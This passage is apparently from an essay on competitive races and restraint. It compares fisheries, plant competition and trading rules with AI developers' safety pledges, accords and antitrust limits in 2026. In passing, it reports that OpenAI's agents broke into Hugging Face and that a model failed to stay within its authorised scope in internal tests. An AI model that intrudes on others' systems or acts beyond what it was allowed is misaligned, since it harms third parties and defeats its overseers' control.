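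Under catch shares, each boat or company owns a fixed percentage of the total allowed catch, so a faster boat no longer gets a larger share. Owners can fish their shares whenever they like and can often sell them. This is Frank's idea of fixing each competitor's share. The fishers of Alanya did this themselves by drawing lots, but here a government does it. After Alaska introduced catch shares for halibut in 1995, the season lasted about eight months.

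Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, compared 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares with similar ones that did not, and found that seasons grew longer on average. A longer season is good evidence that crews stopped racing, but it doesn't show who gained. Regulators usually gave the first shares to boats already in the fishery, so later crews had to buy theirs.

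This was easier than it would be among AI firms because officials can weigh the fish on the dock, and most of these stocks live in waters where one government can exclude foreign boats. The owner of a share also benefits directly if the stock recovers.

### One short plant among AI developers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for models with dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A rewritten version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

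A company that pauses without a lead is like a short plant among tall ones, which loses more from shading than it gains by growing less stem. In Frank's formula, a plant that is ahead of its neighbours can give up its lead and still do as well as they do. Anthropic's revised policy similarly makes restraint conditional on a lead.

Unlike a wheat plant, a firm can watch its neighbours and adjust, and it may have its own reasons to hold back. OpenAI held back unilaterally at least twice in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It later shelved the public release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*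 (2026).

A company whose agents attack strangers risks lawsuits and lost customers whatever its rivals do. Such restraint is more like growing a sturdier stem than a shorter one, because a plant that falls over loses its own grain. OpenAI's pauses therefore don't show that a firm will hold back when the harm falls only on others or appears years later.

### Calls for joint restraint

In July 2026 an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for joint restraint among developers. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing that outside evaluators work inside each company, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting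 for other companies. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right".

Evaluators are the part of the plan that a company can adopt alone without falling far behind, since they do not slow it much. They may find dangers and can report how fast the company is moving. Coordinating the pace would slow it more, but no company can do that by itself. The evaluators could still matter later, since firms are unlikely to agree to slow down together unless each can check that the others have done so.

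Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, pointing out that Meta had already held back one of its own models (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). OpenAI's shelved model supports his point. But both companies found the faults in their models themselves before release, which is when a firm's interest and the public's are most likely to coincide.

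President Trump also rejected outside restraint. By mid-September he was saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Two weeks later he vowed never to "stifle" the technology (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

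On 29 September, the day of that vow, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. Its terms cover internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to Forbes's *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026) and the Associated Press. They concern how a company supervises itself and do not limit how fast it may build. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

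On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). The next day, people from AI companies and some who had recently left them testified about AI risks at a New York City Council hearing. A city or state can regulate what firms do within its borders, but it has little control over how fast AI is developed elsewhere.

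### Rivals in other countries

A rule in one place can push competitors to another, as Eurex's delay seems to have done with the fastest traders. Taiwan's switch was easier to study partly because nearly all trading in Taiwanese shares takes place on one exchange. For AI developers, rivals abroad would be like weeds in a field of short wheat. An American accord does not bind Chinese companies. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on the subject (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but they are still far from agreeing on a common limit.

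Restraint by one country can last longer than this suggests. Assadi observes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it could make their economies more competitive. These countries have not collapsed or been forced to change. He gives two reasons why being less competitive may do unusually little harm at present: people are far richer than they need to be to survive, and technology changes too quickly for the practices best suited to one stage to displace the others before the next begins. He does not expect either condition to last forever. Wealth also gives little protection to AI developers, whose rivals can overtake them in months.

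### Firms that influence their regulator

Unlike wheat plants, firms can lobby those who restrain them. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, a problem later writers call regulatory capture. The trading cases show milder forms of influence. Citadel Securities published its own study of Taiwan and fought the SEC's decision in court. A regulator that depends on the industry for evidence will mostly hear from the firms that can afford to produce it, and in trading these are usually the winners of the race.

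It can also be hard to tell why a firm supports a rule. OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A company might ask for such rules because it wants to slow down but only if its rivals must too, or because it expects the rules to cost small competitors more than they cost it.

One signatory of the White House accord, Nvidia, sells the chips on which most developers train their models. Like a stock exchange that sells traders faster connections, it earns more when its customers race harder. A regulator should therefore not treat Nvidia as a neutral outsider merely because it isn't building the leading models, though this incentive doesn't show that it would weaken an agreement.

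### Agreements that look like cartels

Developers who agreed to slow down together might break antitrust law, which in the United States forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Safety is a weak defence. An American engineering society once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck the rule down, holding that courts could not accept the argument that competition itself was unreasonable, and saying that such arguments should be made to Congress.

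There is good reason for the suspicion. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls so that none would have to fit them before the rest. The carmakers settled. An agreement to release AI models more slowly might protect the public, or it might spare the firms the cost of improving their products, and outsiders could have trouble telling which.

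A statute that set the pace would protect firms from most of this difficulty, because they would be obeying a law and not a private agreement. The White House accord is voluntary, so it probably gives no such protection. Firms do not need protection to follow its current terms, because each can hire an auditor without agreeing with the others on output or prices.

### No control plot

A breeder can test a new variety by growing it beside the old one and comparing the harvests, but a regulator who slows a whole industry has no unslowed version to compare it with. Even for Taiwan's switch, which had a precise date and detailed records from before and after, two groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions because they disagreed about which country to compare Taiwan with and how to measure costs.

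A stock exchange regulator could move a random half of the thousands of shares it oversees to batch auctions and compare the two groups. A similar trial would be hard to run in the AI industry, because it has only a few leading developers, each different from the rest, and the most serious harms may be rare. If no disaster follows a slowdown, its supporters will say that it worked and its critics will say that there was never any danger. The benefits lost to the delay would be just as hard to measure, because nobody can observe what a model would have done if it had been released a year earlier.

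Smaller steps are easier to judge. A regulator could require a test before release and record how often the test finds a fault that the developer missed. The record would show whether the test was useful, though it would leave the larger question of pace open.

### What customers gain from the race

Electronic trading made buying and selling shares much cheaper, and Aquilina and colleagues credit it with clear improvements despite the speed race. Budish and colleagues tried to remove only the part of the race that was useless to investors. An investor who holds a share for ten years gains nothing when a trade happens a few microseconds sooner, so a delay that short does almost no harm.

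The useful and wasteful parts of competition are harder to separate in AI. A developer that releases a model early to beat a rival may skip some testing, but its users also get a better tool sooner, and rivalry keeps the price down. AI has no equivalent of a three-millisecond delay. The closest may be limits on things that customers would not miss, such as untested releases or inflated ratings. Such limits would leave firms free to compete on quality and price.

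### Harder than arms control?

Some writers think the problem lies deeper than the design of any rule. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) sets out five conditions that together produce a coordination failure: (1) several independent actors each choose between restraint and competition; (2) competing harms the others; (3) each does better by competing, whatever the others do; (4) all would be better off if all held back; and (5) no one can easily enforce an agreement. Dasdan argues that AI development meets all five, and compares it with the treaties that limited nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

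Dasdan finds the conditions worse for AI on all eight features. Nobody can separate a system's civilian uses from its military ones, inspectors have little to count, and entering the field costs much less than building a bomb. A country that gives up advanced AI has no substitute for it. Economic and military motives also reinforce each other. Dasdan cites as evidence the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on controlling such weapons.

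Two countries at war are the least likely to hold back, so the drone example is weak evidence about six companies under one government. The claim about cheap entry does not fit the leading models well either, since training them takes large numbers of specialised chips that few companies can make. Dasdan also calculates a "Tragedy Index", which rates AI as orders of magnitude more difficult than nuclear weapons or climate change. That figure depends on how severe one judges each condition to be, and there is no record of AI agreements to check it against. The paper is a preliminary draft by a single author.

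An actor can restrain itself in part and still compete. Eurex had options between stopping the race and leaving it alone, and so does a regulator who asks for a month of testing.

Dasdan cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities can manage a shared resource when the group is small, its boundaries are clear, members can monitor one another, and penalties rise with repeated offences. The leading American developers are a small group, and outside evaluators would help with monitoring. But they have not agreed on penalties, and the group's boundary is unclear as long as it excludes foreign developers.

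Dasdan's other main example, working hours, is more encouraging than the paper's argument about AI. Firms that let staff go home earlier risk losing business to firms that don't, much as an AI developer does if it slows down. Yet one study that Dasdan cites attributes most of the difference in working hours between Europe and the United States to European labour regulation, which unions fought for. Dasdan argues that such rules only partly overcome the pressure to compete, take a lot to maintain, and weaken over time.
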